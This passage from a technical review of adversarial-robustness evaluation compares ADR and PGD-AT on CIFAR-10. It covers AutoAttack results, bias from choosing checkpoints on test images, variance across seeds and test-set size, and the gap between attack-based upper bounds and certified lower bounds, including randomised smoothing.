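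Wu and colleagues tested ADR with AutoAttack and ran three further checks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD-100 fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Adding attack steps beyond about 16 made little difference. Plots of the loss around randomly chosen images showed a smooth surface, with smaller gradients than for PGD-AT. These three checks did not include restarts, other norms or adaptive attacks.

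The check on the number of steps is also weaker than it looks, because PGD stopped improving while its estimate of robust accuracy was still nearly five points too high. The clean accuracies suggest that the published AutoAttack results come from the first of five training runs. That run's network kept 55.13% accuracy under PGD-100 but only 50.38% under AutoAttack.

### Choosing checkpoints and repeating runs

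Zhang and colleagues apparently chose each checkpoint by its score on the test images, which favours lucky checkpoints. If chance moves each score independently by about 0.2 points, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good checkpoints will appear about half a point better than it is. This bias may not cancel in a comparison between methods, because PGD-AT stays near its best robust accuracy only briefly before declining, while a network with an averaged teacher stays near its best for longer, so it has more near-best checkpoints to choose from.

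Wu and colleagues selected the checkpoint on held-out images, which removes the bias. But they used PGD-10 for the selection, and this can favour a checkpoint whose misleading gradients weaken the attack. A short attack on a margin loss takes the same time and should be more reliable for a method with soft targets.

Retraining the same classifier with a different random seed also changes the result. In five runs of each method, Wu and colleagues measured accuracies under PGD-100 of 52.28% to 52.80% for PGD-AT and 54.73% to 55.13% for ADR. The sample standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.14 points. The difference between one run of each method therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so a lead of less than half a point could easily be chance. By this threshold, the averaged teacher's 0.45-point lead over temporal ensembling on CIFAR-10 is not reliable, but ADR's 1.57-point lead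 over PGD-AT is. The threshold is approximate, because the reruns did not include AutoAttack and another network or data set may vary more.

For both methods, the first of the five runs had the highest robust accuracy, so its AutoAttack scores are probably about 0.2 points above average. This hardly changes the gain from ADR.

Extra runs do not remove the uncertainty from a limited number of test images. With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points. When two networks are tested on the same images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on 10% of the images, the standard error is about 0.3 points. Testing on only 1,000 images to save time would raise it to 1.0 points, more than half of ADR's 1.57-point gain.

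### Measured and certified robustness

A successful attack proves that a network is not robust on an image, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. PGD-AT+MT scores 50.75% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is at most 50.75%. Comparing these upper bounds can rank two networks in the wrong order, as happened with logit pairing.

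Stronger attacks give a tighter upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, so RobustBench lists each defence's best known accuracy (the lowest measured under any attack) beside its AutoAttack result. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one found by automatic search. The search can find a stronger ensemble, but the accuracy measured with it is still an upper bound.

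Certification gives a lower bound. It proves, for a particular image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class. The simplest proof uses the true class's lead over its strongest rival. If that lead can shrink by at most K for each unit of change in the pixel values, then an image is safe whenever

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i > K\epsilon.$$

With a lead of 2 and a budget of 8/255, K would have to be below 64. It is hard to find a proven value of K that small. Multiplying the worst cases of all the layers gives a valid bound, but the bound is usually enormous because the worst cases rarely occur together.

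Mosbach and colleagues note that lower bounds are usually too small to be useful unless training deliberately increases them. Such training may interfere with the defence under test, so a developer cannot add a certificate to PGD-AT+MT and leave the rest unchanged. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on data sets like CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

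Randomised smoothing works with any network. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, and a larger majority guarantees the result against larger perturbations. The guarantee usually covers perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so the guarantee would have to extend to that length to cover the usual budget. The guarantee would also apply only to the vote, not to the network's prediction on a single image, and the network would need to be accurate on very noisy images, which neither PGD-AT+MT nor ADR trains it to classify.
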